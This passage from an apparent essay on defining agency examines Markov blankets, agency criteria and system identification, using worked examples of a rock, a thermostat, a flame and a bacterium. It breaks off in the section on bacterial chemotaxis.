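Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" has become the standard demonstration that blankets can form by themselves. Particles move through a viscous fluid and affect one another over short distances through mechanical and electrochemical forces. By design, a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. The particles gather into a blob.

Friston then recorded which particles electrochemically affected which others at the end of the run, and took the eight most densely connected as the inside. Their blanket consists of the particles that affect the eight, the particles the eight affect, and any other particles that affect that second group. A blanket particle is sensory if outside particles affect it directly, and active otherwise. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounds the eight inner particles like a cell membrane.

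Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the forces act only over short distances and the particles are densely packed. They also point out that much of the result depended on Friston's choices. He decided that the inside should have eight particles, and he counted electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones. A different threshold for when one particle counts as affecting another would have produced a very different network. He also assumed that the soup had settled down by the time he stopped the run.

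Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They compare Pearl blankets to contour lines, which help us read a map but aren't part of the landscape, and Friston blankets to rivers, which are. In their view, much of the literature treats Pearl blankets as if they were Friston blankets. They allow that someone might defend Friston blankets with further philosophical premises, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish them.

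Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that inferring real boundaries from useful models is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two readings where Bruineberg and colleagues draw a sharp line. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder" for a different reason. Unlike a mere observer, anyone who wants to learn the effects of their own actions has to represent the boundary between themselves and the world.

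Neither commentary removes the modeller's choices. We can still test how much those choices matter by repeating the analysis with six inner particles or ten, or with mechanical forces included. If the same ring of particles appeared each time, we would have some reason to think that it was a feature of the soup and not just of the analysis.

### Is a rock all blanket?

A rock has an obvious boundary and usually keeps it for longer than any organism does, so people who want blankets to exclude rocks have to add a condition. The reader of *Decomposing Agency* who denied that a rock has an interior argued that it is all blanket. When we press on the surface, the surface atoms move their neighbours, which move theirs, so the whole rock takes the push and pushes back. Cutting a layer off a rock only exposes more rock, whereas an organism usually dies if we cut off its surface.

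Whether a rock is all blanket depends on which inputs we have already chosen to record. The description works reasonably well if the inputs are forces, because the position of a rigid rock's surface fixes the position of everything within it. It fails if the inputs are heat. A hot rock dropped into a stream is soon cold on the outside but still hot in the middle, and in a cubic metre of granite, a change of temperature takes many hours to reach the centre. The temperature at the centre meets all the blanket's requirements for an interior variable, and it affects how the surface will warm or cool later.

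Another proposal is to set upper and lower limits on how much information crosses the blanket. The upper limit would exclude pure noise, and the lower limit is meant to exclude rocks, on the grounds that they are too cut off from their surroundings. But a rock's temperature, read to the nearest tenth of a degree over a range of 50 degrees, can take about 500 values and so carry up to about 9 bits, while a thermostat's switch carries at most one. A lower limit high enough to exclude the rock would probably exclude the thermostat too, and perhaps a bacterium whose only recorded output was whether it was running or tumbling.

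### Searching for boundaries automatically

One program for finding blankets in unlabelled data starts with a table of numbers recorded over time. It discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε. If the test fails, the program divides the variables into fewer groups and tries again. Finally, it labels each variable as sensory, active, internal or external.

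In a test on a simulation of several simple controllers in a shared environment, the program quickly merged controllers that interacted or drew on the same resources into a single agent. This is partly because the definition requires a blanket between agents, and variables that affect each other directly have none between them. The search also favors merging, because it uses fewer groups whenever a test fails. But people who talk to each other or share a kitchen remain separate people, so a method that merges whatever interacts will miss many of the agents we care about.

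The program also merged separate systems that did the same thing. If several solar panels stand far apart but respond identically to the sun, it treats them as one agent. The author found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. It is hard to see how the program could do better with only a passive record, though an experimenter could tell the panels apart by shading one of them.

Variables that rarely changed also caused errors, and the author rewrote the simulated controllers to avoid them. This is a serious limitation for our purposes, because a sleeping agent should still count as an agent. The program would discard a dormant bacterium at the first step because it hardly changes. Someone also has to choose ε and decide which variables go into the table. The program has not yet found agents in real-world data.

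### Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected to any account that lets an observer draw an agent's boundary. The observer is also an agent, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on without end. They concluded that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

The regress is a problem only if something becomes an agent because someone has drawn a line around it, rather than the line marking a boundary that already exists. Barandiaran and colleagues also offer a rule for drawing the line, which is useful whether or not the regress is a problem. Under this rule, a system is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps to sustain at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Anything the network depends on that does not depend on the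 network in return belongs to the surroundings.

The rule gives the flame a fairly definite boundary. The melting, evaporation and burning that sustain one another are inside, while the solid wax and the surrounding air are outside because neither depends on the flame. The rule also excludes the thermostat, because its parts do not decay when separated and its maker joined them into a unit.

Having this kind of individuality is the first of their three conditions for agency. The next, "interactional asymmetry", is that the agent is the source of its activity. They consider defining the source by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird steers while the wind supplies most of the energy. They also consider a statistical test of whether changes in the system tend to come before changes in its surroundings. This struggles with someone who dives off a cliff, because after the first instant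 the dive looks much like an accidental fall. They settle on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. In slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q.

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its surroundings alike. The third, which holds only for a certain interval, lets the system change some of the conditions. For instance, the diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on solid ground to free fall.

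Their last condition, normativity, is that the agent regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. In the simplest cases, the norm comes from what the system needs in order to keep going. They illustrate the three conditions with five examples:

| System | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
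| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A flame, which is not among Barandiaran and colleagues' examples, comes uncomfortably close to passing their test for agency. It creates its own updraught, which changes the conditions of its interaction with the air in a way that keeps it burning. They could reply that the updraught is just part of burning and does not regulate it. This reply resembles Allen and Bickhard's remark that a flame can do only one thing, and it is just as hard to state in terms of inputs and outputs.

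Barandiaran and colleagues say that we must look inside the system to judge all three conditions, and that judging them from behaviour alone, if it is possible at all, rests on much weaker evidence. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still bases agency on the internal organisation of systems that need a flow of energy to persist.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel and colleagues accept these conditions as a starting point, but split the last into having a goal and adapting one's outputs to it. They argue that judging each of the resulting four conditions requires first making an arbitrary choice. The four choices together make up a *reference frame*.

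They claim that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities can depend on which one we choose. They admit that this condition may differ from the others, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about, and it is no paradox if a thermostat controls something and a heated room does not. They therefore don't base their argument on boundaries alone.

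On the source of action, Abel and colleagues describe a wrecking ball that knocks over a wall. One could say that the wall performs the action of falling, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. When a bird flaps its wings, the action seems to come from the bird. They claim that in some cases there are two plausible sets of causal variables, one that identifies an agent and one that rules it out. They base this on work by Kenton and colleagues, whose method for discovering agents depends on which variables are in the causal model. On goals, Abel and colleagues argue that every system's outputs fit some goal, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

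Their claim about adaptation goes back to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh. They quote his 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. Suppose a simple thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it. The thermostat adapts every time it switches if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if only a change in the rule counts. Abel and colleagues claim that many systems likewise count as adaptive under at least one frame and not under another.

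Specifying which of the two meanings of "adaptive" we intend settles the case of the thermostat, but not that of systems that learn. Because f covers every possible input history, it already includes whatever a system would learn from each one. A rat therefore has the same f before and after it learns its way through a maze. We can say that its rule has changed only if we define the rule more narrowly, perhaps as the rat's response to what it sees now, which is a further choice.

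Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. Their own approach does not entirely avoid the problem, because it aims to measure how a system transforms its inputs, and they acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is often fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another, as in every organism.

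A property can depend on the reference frame without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one into the other. But Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rule for agency, so for now the comparison with speed is only partly reassuring. They leave a precise definition of reference frames, a proof of their main claim and the question of how to choose a frame to future work.

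To restore objectivity, we could fix a set of permitted frames in advance, the same for every system, and count a system as an agent if it passes in at least one of them. Whether it passes is then a fact about the system, which answers Kagan and colleagues, although we still choose the permitted frames. Requiring a system to pass in every frame would be too strict, because nothing would then be an agent. Even a bacterium behaves much like a very small rock if we record only the forces on it and the motion of its centre of mass. The one-frame rule does make it much harder to show that something is not an agent. One well-chosen record may be enough to show that a bacterium is an agent, but to show that a rock is not, we have to rule out every permitted choice of inputs and outputs, including forces and heat.

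## How system identification builds a model from a record

After fixing the boundary and choosing the variables, an observer must infer the rule f from a record of inputs and outputs. Engineers do this routinely and call it *system identification*. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, trace the work on linear systems to the late 1950s. They use three ingredients that Lotfi Zadeh singled out in the early 1960s: the data, a set of candidate models, and a criterion for how well a model matches the data. They also add a check on the finished model. If this procedure could return "agent" as an answer, it would largely settle how to tell agents from non-agents, so this section follows it in detail.

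Take a rock whose time constant C/h is 2 hours. An engineer puts it in a chamber, sets the air temperature u, and reads the rock's temperature x every 10 minutes. If the air holds steady between readings, the gap between rock and air shrinks each time by a factor of e^(−10/120), or about 0.92. So

x(t+1) = 0.92 x(t) + 0.08 u(t).

The engineer doesn't know this. They have two columns of numbers and want to recover the equation from them.

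### Exciting the system

The engineer has to vary the input. If they leave the chamber at 15 degrees all day, the rock stays at 15 degrees too. With the model x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), every line of the record then gives the same equation, 15 = 15a + 15b, and any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. One pair describes a rock that matches the air by the next reading, and another describes a rock with a time constant of about 17 hours.

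Varying the input at the wrong speed is nearly as bad. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, gives the example of a driver who slows down before a speed bump to avoid setting off the car's suspension. If the air in the chamber swings 10 degrees either side of its average over a month, the rock stays within 0.2 degrees of the air's temperature, and the record looks much like one from a rock that responds at once. If the air makes the same swing every minute, the rock has too little time to respond much, and its temperature moves by little more than a hundredth of a degree either way.

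Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it varies in enough ways to determine the model's unknown parameters. Aguirre measures this variety by counting the frequencies in the input. A linear system turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, so each frequency shows only how much the system shrinks or enlarges the wave and how far the output lags. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) links excitation to uniqueness, which means that only one set of parameters gives the best fit.

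The best input also depends on which models the engineer plans to fit. For a linear system with one unknown time constant τ, Schoukens and Ljung recommend a single sine wave of frequency 1/τ. By our calculation this must be the angular frequency, so the period is 2πτ, or about 12.6 hours for the rock. If the engineer instead wants to estimate the response after each delay separately, without assuming a time constant, the best input is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally.

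The size of the swings matters too. Someone fitting a linear model usually keeps them small, because most systems are close to linear over a narrow range. Fitting a nonlinear model requires large swings. If we vary the room temperature only between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, a thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 will never switch, and we will record a constant output.

The test should also be short enough that the system itself doesn't change. A rock changes very little in a week, but a candle burns down in an evening and a well-fed bacterium may divide within the hour.

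An engineer who has only a passive record can't design the input, but can search the record for stretches where the input happened to vary usefully. For a rock outdoors, sunrise or a passing cloud would provide such variation.

The engineer must also decide how often to take readings. With one every 12 hours, the coefficient 0.92 would become e^(−6), or about 0.002, and each reading would seem not to depend on the one before. With one every second, it would become 0.9999, and successive readings would be almost identical, which makes the calculations sensitive to small numerical errors. Aguirre suggests recording more often than necessary and then discarding some of the readings.

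### Choosing a model class

Before fitting anything, the engineer chooses a *model class*, the set of candidate models from which they will select one using the data. The choice depends partly on how much physics they want to build in. Schoukens and Ljung arrange models by colour, from "snow-white" models that physical theory specifies completely to black-box models that assume nothing about the mechanism. Models in between, such as a heat equation with unknown constants, are shades of grey.

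When engineers ask what type of system they are dealing with, they usually mean the features in this table:

| Feature | Meaning | Rock | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or nonlinear | Whether the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each | Nearly linear | Nonlinear |
| Order | How many numbers are needed to summarise the past | One | One, which is either on or off |
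| Time constants | How quickly the effects of past inputs fade | 2 hours | None, because it holds its setting until the temperature crosses a limit |
| Noise model | How errors and unrecorded influences enter | Thermometer errors, stray draughts | Errors at the sensor |

Schoukens and Ljung describe a test for nonlinearity. The engineer builds the input from sine waves at selected odd multiples of a basic frequency. A linear system responds only at those frequencies. A system that squares its input also responds at even multiples, and one that cubes it responds at odd multiples that the engineer left out. The engineer can therefore find out whether a linear model is adequate before fitting one.

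The model class also determines what the model predicts for untried inputs. A few data points are enough to determine a linear model's predictions for every input, but if the model can be nonlinear, data from one region may reveal nothing about the rest. Most of the identified f therefore comes from the model class rather than the record. An engineer who tests the rock between 10 and 30 degrees and fits a linear model will predict that in air at 2,000 degrees the rock eventually reaches 2,000 degrees and stays solid, when it would actually melt.

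### Fitting by least squares

To fit the model, the engineer chooses a and b to minimise the sum of squared errors,

J(a, b) = Σ [x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t)]².

With perfect readings, three of them are enough. Suppose the rock starts at 10 degrees and the engineer sets the air to 30. The next two readings are 11.6 and 13.072, which give

11.6 = 10a + 30b

13.072 = 11.6a + 30b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.472 = 1.6a, so a = 0.92 and b = 0.08.

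Real thermometers are less precise. If this one shows only tenths of a degree, the last reading is 13.1, and the same calculation gives a ≈ 0.94 and a time constant of about 2 hours 35 minutes. Rounding the reading by less than three hundredths of a degree has added more than half an hour to the estimate. Such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of readings, so engineers use least squares on a long record instead of solving two equations.

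Some errors do not cancel. A draught that cools the rock changes its later temperatures, whereas a thermometer error changes only the reading. But the engineer uses each reading both as the output to be predicted and as the starting point for the next prediction, so a thermometer error affects two successive lines of the sum. Aguirre warns that least squares is biased when errors are correlated in this way. Here, the bias makes the rock seem to adjust to the air temperature faster than it does. If the air temperature varies independently from one reading to the next, and the thermometer errors have a twentieth of the variance of the rock's temperature, then even an endless record gives a ≈ 0.88 and a time constant of about an hour and a quarter. The usual remedies are to model the noise explicitly or to use a different fitting method.

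### Choosing the order

A rock isn't the same temperature throughout. The engineer might describe it better with one temperature for the surface and another for the core, which makes the model second-order. Adding a third layer might be better still.

Adding a term to a model like this reduces the error on the data used for the fit or leaves it the same. A model with as many parameters as data points can usually reproduce the record exactly, including every thermometer error, and is then likely to predict badly. Engineers therefore penalise larger models. They commonly use Akaike's criterion, which adds 2 for each parameter to N ln(J/N), where N is the number of readings, and choose the model with the lowest total. For a day of readings from the rock, N is 144, so an extra parameter has to cut the squared error by about 1.4 per cent to be worth including.

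Aguirre says that a limited record usually fits more than one model structure, and that quantifying this uncertainty remains an open problem.

### Checking the model on fresh data

Finally, the engineer tests the model on data not used to fit it, often a third of the record, set aside in advance. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) states that engineers judge a model mainly by how well it explains new data and whether it has the properties they need, not by whether its error on the old data reaches zero.

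Testing a model on fresh data one step at a time can make a useless model look good. The model x(t+1) = x(t), for example, predicts that the rock's temperature never changes. If the rock is 5 degrees cooler than the air, it will warm by only 0.4 degrees before the next reading, so each single prediction looks quite good. But if we give the model only the starting temperature and let it run on its own predictions, the predicted temperature will never rise. Aguirre calls one-step predictions "close to useless" for validation for this reason.

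Schoukens and Ljung give a real example in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The input is the pump voltage and the output is the water level in the lower tank. A black-box model using 15 past inputs and outputs had an error of 0.057 per cent when it predicted one reading ahead, but 4.62 per cent when it ran on its own predictions. A simple physical model had an error of 5.93 per cent on fresh data, which fell to 1.78 per cent when researchers added terms for losses in the flow. The improvement was far greater than accounting for these losses should have produced, because the new terms also made up for other flaws in the model.

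A model can pass validation even if the names of its parts are misleading. Schoukens and Ljung describe validation as subjective and pragmatic, and they want engineers to ask whether the model solves their problem.

### The rock and the forecaster

Suppose that everything goes well and the engineer recovers the equation x(t+1) = 0.92 x(t) + 0.08 u(t). A colleague then gives them another record, in which u is a series of noisy measurements and x is the output of a forecasting program. The program uses exponential smoothing, which means moving the old forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest measurement:

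x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.08 [u(t) − x(t)].

Multiplying this out gives the rock's equation. Identification returns the same model for both.

One might think of exponential smoothing as a crude rule that hardly counts as estimating anything. But for some problems it is the best rule there is. Suppose the measurements come from a hidden quantity that follows a random walk, which means that it moves by an independent random step between measurements. The standard way to track such a quantity is a *Kalman filter*, which weighs each new measurement against the estimate so far according to how uncertain each is. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, show that once this filter has settled down, it is exactly an exponential smoother. If K is the weight it gives to each new measurement, and q is the variance of the hidden steps divided by the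 variance of the measurement errors, then

K² + qK − q = 0.

For K = 0.08, this gives q = 0.08²/0.92, or about 0.007. (This figure and the others for the rock are our own calculations.)

We can check this by following the filter through one cycle, with the variance of the measurement errors set to 1. Just before a measurement, the variance of the filter's error is about 0.087, so the filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.087/1.087, or 0.08. The measurement reduces the variance to 0.08, and the next hidden step adds 0.007, which brings it back to 0.087.

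Therefore, if the air temperature in the chamber consists of a slowly wandering level plus independent random fluctuations, in the right proportions, the rock's temperature estimates that level with the smallest average squared error possible from past air temperatures.

In 1960 the economist John Muth used the same reasoning on people. Milton Friedman had proposed that people form expectations by a rule that amounts to exponential smoothing. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Muth looked for a process that this rule forecasts optimally and found a random walk plus independent noise. People might well be trying to forecast their incomes, but the mathematics works equally well for a rock, so the existence of a forecasting problem doesn't show that anything is trying to solve it.

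The rock and the filter match exactly only once the filter has settled. A Kalman filter that starts with no information gives its first measurement a weight of 1, its second about 0.5 and its third about 0.34, and the weight is still 0.086 at the twentieth. The rock gives every input a weight of 0.08. An experimenter could therefore tell them apart by switching the filter off and on again, if the switch is among the permitted inputs. A plain exponential smoother that starts from a preset forecast has no settling period, and differs from the rock only in what it is made of and what its numbers represent.

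### Systems that no experiment can tell apart

Two systems are *input-output equivalent* if no experiment on their inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The rock and the smoother are equivalent to the extent that the equation holds for the rock. Two rocks are also equivalent if one has twice the heat capacity and twice the rate of heat loss of the other, because C and h affect the readings in the chamber only through their ratio, C/h. No amount of data from the chamber will therefore give the engineer C or h separately.

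The same thing happens with the internal variables of a more complicated model. Suppose we describe a rock by its surface temperature s, which we can measure, and its core temperature c, which we can't:

s(t+1) = 0.8 s(t) + 0.1 c(t) + 0.1 u(t)

c(t+1) = 0.1 s(t) + 0.9 c(t).

Here the air warms the surface, and the surface warms the core. Now describe the same rock by the average of the two temperatures, m, and the difference between them, d = s − c:

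m(t+1) = 0.95 m(t) − 0.025 d(t) + 0.05 u(t)

d(t+1) = −0.1 m(t) + 0.75 d(t) + 0.1 u(t).

The surface temperature is now m + d/2, and every series of inputs produces the same surface temperatures as before. But the first pair of equations suggests that the rock contains a variable that the air affects only indirectly, while the second pair suggests that it doesn't.

Engineers call each pair of equations a *state-space model*. Eliminating the internal variables leaves the relation between input and output, called the *transfer function*. For the simple rock it is 0.08/(z − 0.92), where z stands for moving forward by one reading. A state-space model is *minimal* if no model with fewer internal variables has the same transfer function. For linear systems, any two minimal models with the same transfer function differ only by a change of coordinates, like the change from s and c to m and d. Such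 a change preserves the order and the time constants, but not what the individual variables represent. Both descriptions of the layered rock have two internal variables, and time constants of about 33 minutes and 4 hours 17 minutes.

Models that aren't minimal can differ even more. We could seal a clock inside the rock without changing the transfer function, if the clock's heat were negligible.

Edward Moore proved similar results in 1956 for machines with a finite number of internal states. His experimenter can feed in any sequence of inputs and watch the outputs, but can't open the machine. For example, a lamp with a single on-off button might have two states and alternate between them. Another might have four states and step through them in a circle, with the light off in the first and third and on in the second and fourth. The four states also record whether the lamp has completed an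 odd or even number of on-off cycles, but this never affects the light, so nobody could discover it by pressing the button.

### How poor data widen the ambiguity

An engineer with unlimited time could at least narrow the candidates to a single class of equivalent systems, but a finite record usually leaves more than one. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish. The device mentioned earlier, which behaves like a thermostat for a million readings and then changes, is an example. To rule out such cases, the experimenter has to assume a limit on how many states the machine has, which is a choice of model class.

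A poor input has the same effect even if the record is very long. If the chamber stays at 15 degrees, a year of readings fits a rock with any time constant. A single sine wave reveals only a lag and a change in size. That is enough to determine the two unknowns in the simple rock, but the layered rock has more, so many different layered rocks would match the same response.

Measurement error makes this worse by obscuring the differences that remain. In the month-long swing described earlier, rocks with time constants of 1 hour and 2 hours never differ by more than 0.09 degrees, so they are barely distinguishable with a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree. The fit can also go wrong in other ways when the output affects the input, as a thermostat's heater affects the room temperature.

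The engineer can reduce all these ambiguities with a richer input, a longer record or a better thermometer, but none of these improvements will distinguish the rock from the smoother.

### Levels of knowledge

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, has borrowed ideas from system identification to describe what we might know about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers the agent's full input-output behaviour, which here means f. *White-box* knowledge also includes the algorithm that produces the behaviour, but not what its parts are for. *Labelled white-box* knowledge adds labels for those parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

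Armstrong separates knowledge of a system from access to it. Someone who can run a system in every possible situation has complete black-box access, and so could in principle gain complete black-box knowledge. It is difficult to infer the algorithm from that knowledge, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only by including extra steps that do nothing. Even when the algorithm is known, we can label its parts in many ways. He argues that choosing the labels is the harder problem, because a preference for simple explanations helps us choose between algorithms but not between labels such as belief and preference.

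For the rock and the smoother, black-box knowledge is the equation. With white-box knowledge, we would know whether heat is flowing through stone or a processor is doing arithmetic. We could call x an estimate and u the evidence for it only at the labelled level. We could equally label the smoother's x "warmth", and the arithmetic would still work.

Armstrong observes that engineers make such choices by picking a model that works for their purpose, such as controlling a machine. Linear regression is fine for a rough job, but nobody would use it to calibrate a sensitive particle detector if much better models were available. This approach fits Schoukens and Ljung's view of validation. It also means that an engineer can stop when the predictions are good enough, without deciding whether x is an estimate or a temperature.

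Identification gives us an approximation to f over the range of inputs we tried, along with its type in the engineer's sense. We might find that the rock is linear, first-order and slow, that the thermostat is a nonlinear switch with two states, and that the bacterium's output is random, with probabilities that depend on recent sugar concentrations. We need this information because a behavioural criterion has to be applied to f. But "agent" is not one of the types that identification returns, so we can't use identification alone to decide whether the system is an agent. We could add a class of goal-seeking models and see whether one of them fits, but we would first have to say what makes a model goal-seeking. If optimal forecasting counts, then the rock's equation belongs to both the goal-seeking class and the mechanical one, and it fits the record equally well in each.

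## Sorting systems by memory and by changes in their response

Engineers sort systems by order, time constants and linearity, and none of these types corresponds to agency. In a preprint released in January 2026 without peer review, Kagan and colleagues propose a simpler scheme meant to address agency directly. It sorts systems by whether their past has no effect on their response to an input, affects it through a memory, or changes the rule that determines the response.

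### The three classes

Write uₜ for the input at time t, yₜ for the output, and εₜ for a random error that averages zero. A Class I system has no memory, and its output is a multiple of its present input:

yₜ = gₜuₜ + εₜ.

The gain gₜ may drift, but the input does not cause the drift. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the output, up to the error. Kagan and colleagues give as examples an ordinary resistor, a simple reflex, and a Rube Goldberg machine, which passes a push along a long chain of fixed steps.

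A Class II system applies a fixed transformation M:

yₜ = M[uₜ] + εₜ.

M may filter the input, cut it off at a threshold, or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs. Kagan and colleagues intend M to cover memory, although the notation shows only the present input. One generally can't recover the input from the output. Their examples include an electronic low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. They also suggest one type of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they do not consciously see.

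In Class III the transformation itself changes, in a way that depends on the system's own output:

yₜ = Mₜ[uₜ] + εₜ

Mₜ₊₁ = G(Mₜ, yₜ).

Here G is the rule for how the transformation changes. Kagan and colleagues put biological neural networks in this class, along with recurrent neural networks, programs that feed some of their own activity back in as input.

They claim that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but not that every Class III system is one. A single clear agent outside Class III would therefore refute the claim, but a flame inside it would not. Non-agents still matter, because a condition that nearly everything meets isn't much use. They matter more if we accept Kagan and colleagues' further remark that one can regard adaptivity in this sense as "a minimal expression of agency".

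### The simulations

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device for each class. For Class I, they used a "thermostatic switch", which multiplies its input by one of two gains, and a regular square wave switches between them. For Class II, they used an ideal memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. An internal state moves the resistance between a high and a low limit, and relaxes when the voltage is off. For Class III, they added two slow variables to the memristor. One scales the incoming signal and the other shifts it, and both change when running averages of the device's internal activity move away from set targets.

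They first drove each device with a sine wave and plotted output against input. The switch produced two fixed lines, one for each gain. The ideal memristor traced the same loop in every cycle. The loop formed because the device's memory made its output differ between rising and falling input. The adaptive memristor's loop kept shifting during the last 50 seconds of the run.

They then increased the input frequency smoothly from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. They fitted a straight line to output against input in a 4-second window that moved forward about a second at a time. The slope estimates the gain, and the intercept estimates the bias, or baseline. Both stayed constant for the switch. The ideal memristor's gain varied briefly at the start and then settled to a constant. The adaptive memristor's gain fell at first and then rose clearly after 30 to 40 seconds, as the input became faster,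 while its bias drifted up and later down.

Finally, they used a square-wave input and measured how long the output took to change sign after the input did. This delay was zero for the switch, small and constant for the ideal memristor, and small but steadily growing for the adaptive memristor.

The measurements distinguish these three devices, but neither a drifting loop nor a changing slope proves that a rule is changing. If we put a cold rock in a chamber where the air temperature swings every minute around a warm average, the rock's loop will drift upwards for hours as it warms, although the equation for its temperature stays the same.

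The frequency sweep has a similar problem, because a fixed filter can treat slow and fast signals differently. We calculate that a fixed filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds that blocks slow signals and passes fast ones would have a slope of about 0.004 at the start of the sweep and 0.98 at the end. An experimenter could check for this by sweeping back down. A fixed filter with a short memory gives the same slope at 1 cycle per second in both directions, but a system that has adapted in the meantime may give a different one. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a varying gain can indicate either memory or adaptation, and they do not claim to quantify adaptivity precisely.

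### The thermostat and the rock

Kagan and colleagues do not classify rocks, flames or bacteria, so we classified those ourselves. They classify thermostats inconsistently, listing "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though these are two names for the same kind of device.

Their simulation doesn't resolve this, because the simulated device is not much like a real thermostat. An outside signal operates its switch on a fixed schedule, regardless of its input, and its output never affects its input. A real thermostat switches because of its input, which the equation for Class I rules out. Even the simplest kind, which turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above, belongs in Class II, since 5 degrees and 19 degrees produce the same output.

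A thermostat with two limits, 19 and 21 degrees, also fits the equations for Class III. If the heater is on, it stays on unless the room is above 21 degrees. If the heater is off, it stays off unless the room is below 19. The rule for the next reading therefore depends on the last output, as those equations require.

The rock seems to belong in Class II, because it is a low-pass filter. With u for the air temperature and y for the rock's, its equation is

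yₜ = 0.92yₜ₋₁ + 0.08uₜ.

But we can treat everything except uₜ as part of the rule. The rule Mₜ is then "multiply the input by 0.08 and add 0.92yₜ₋₁", and the next rule, Mₜ₊₁, adds 0.92yₜ instead. The rule changes with the rock's own output, so the rock also fits the Class III equations.

The ideal memristor fits them for the same reason. Its output current changes the internal state that sets the resistance for the next input. Kagan and colleagues call its transformation fixed because the law governing the internal state stays the same, but the law governing the adaptive memristor's two extra variables also stays the same. A recurrent neural network can also run with all its weights fixed while only its internal state changes. In each case, we can describe a variable as part of either the system's state or its rule without changing the full behaviour f.

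The verbal definition is more helpful. For Class III, it requires a change in the parameters that couple the input to the internal state. The rock's coupling stays at 0.08, so the rock is not in Class III.

We can turn this into an experiment by giving a system the same extra input, or *probe*, after different histories, and comparing what it does with what it would have done without the probe. If the air is 10 degrees warmer for ten minutes, the rock ends up 0.8 degrees warmer than it would have been, no matter what has happened to it that week. In any linear system with fixed parameters, the difference a probe makes never depends on earlier inputs. This test depends only on f, so a behavioural criterion can use it.

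The thermostat with two limits still passes the test. When a room at 20 degrees briefly cools to 18, the heater turns on if it was off, or stays on if it was already running.

### The flame

A newly lit candle has little melted wax and a small flame. The flame grows as its heat melts more wax. A draught that would have put it out at first may later only bend it.

A campfire of damp wood behaves similarly, because its heat dries its own fuel. As a toy model, let uₜ be the air supply and yₜ the heat output, and suppose that each unit of heat dries the wood enough to raise the gain by 0.1:

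yₜ = gₜuₜ

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + 0.1yₜ.

If the gain starts at 1 and the fire gets one unit of air per step, the gain grows by 10 per cent each step and nearly doubles in seven. An extra puff of air then produces almost twice as much extra heat as at the start. (A real fire levels off once the wood is dry.) The fire's own output changes the coupling between its input and output, so the fire is in Class III even on the stricter reading.

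Kagan and colleagues could reply that the wood is not part of the fire. Drying the wood would then change the fire's input but might leave the fire's own rule unchanged. This reply works less well for the candle, because the boundary rule of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde puts the melting inside the system. A newly lit candle would still count as changing its own response, at least until the supply of melted wax became steady.

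The equations do not require G to improve anything, though one might argue that adaptation should. Adding that requirement would not by itself exclude the flame, because melting wax helps to keep it alight. Excluding it would also require an account of what counts as an improvement.

### The bacterium

The condition would fail if a clear agent fell outside Class III, so the bacterium is the more important test. In *E. coli*, a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 seconds, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. To study the response to a chemical, biologists can hold the cell in place by fixing one of its flagella, the filaments that drive it, to glass. The flagellum's motor then turns the cell body, in one direction when a free cell would run and in the other when it would tumble.

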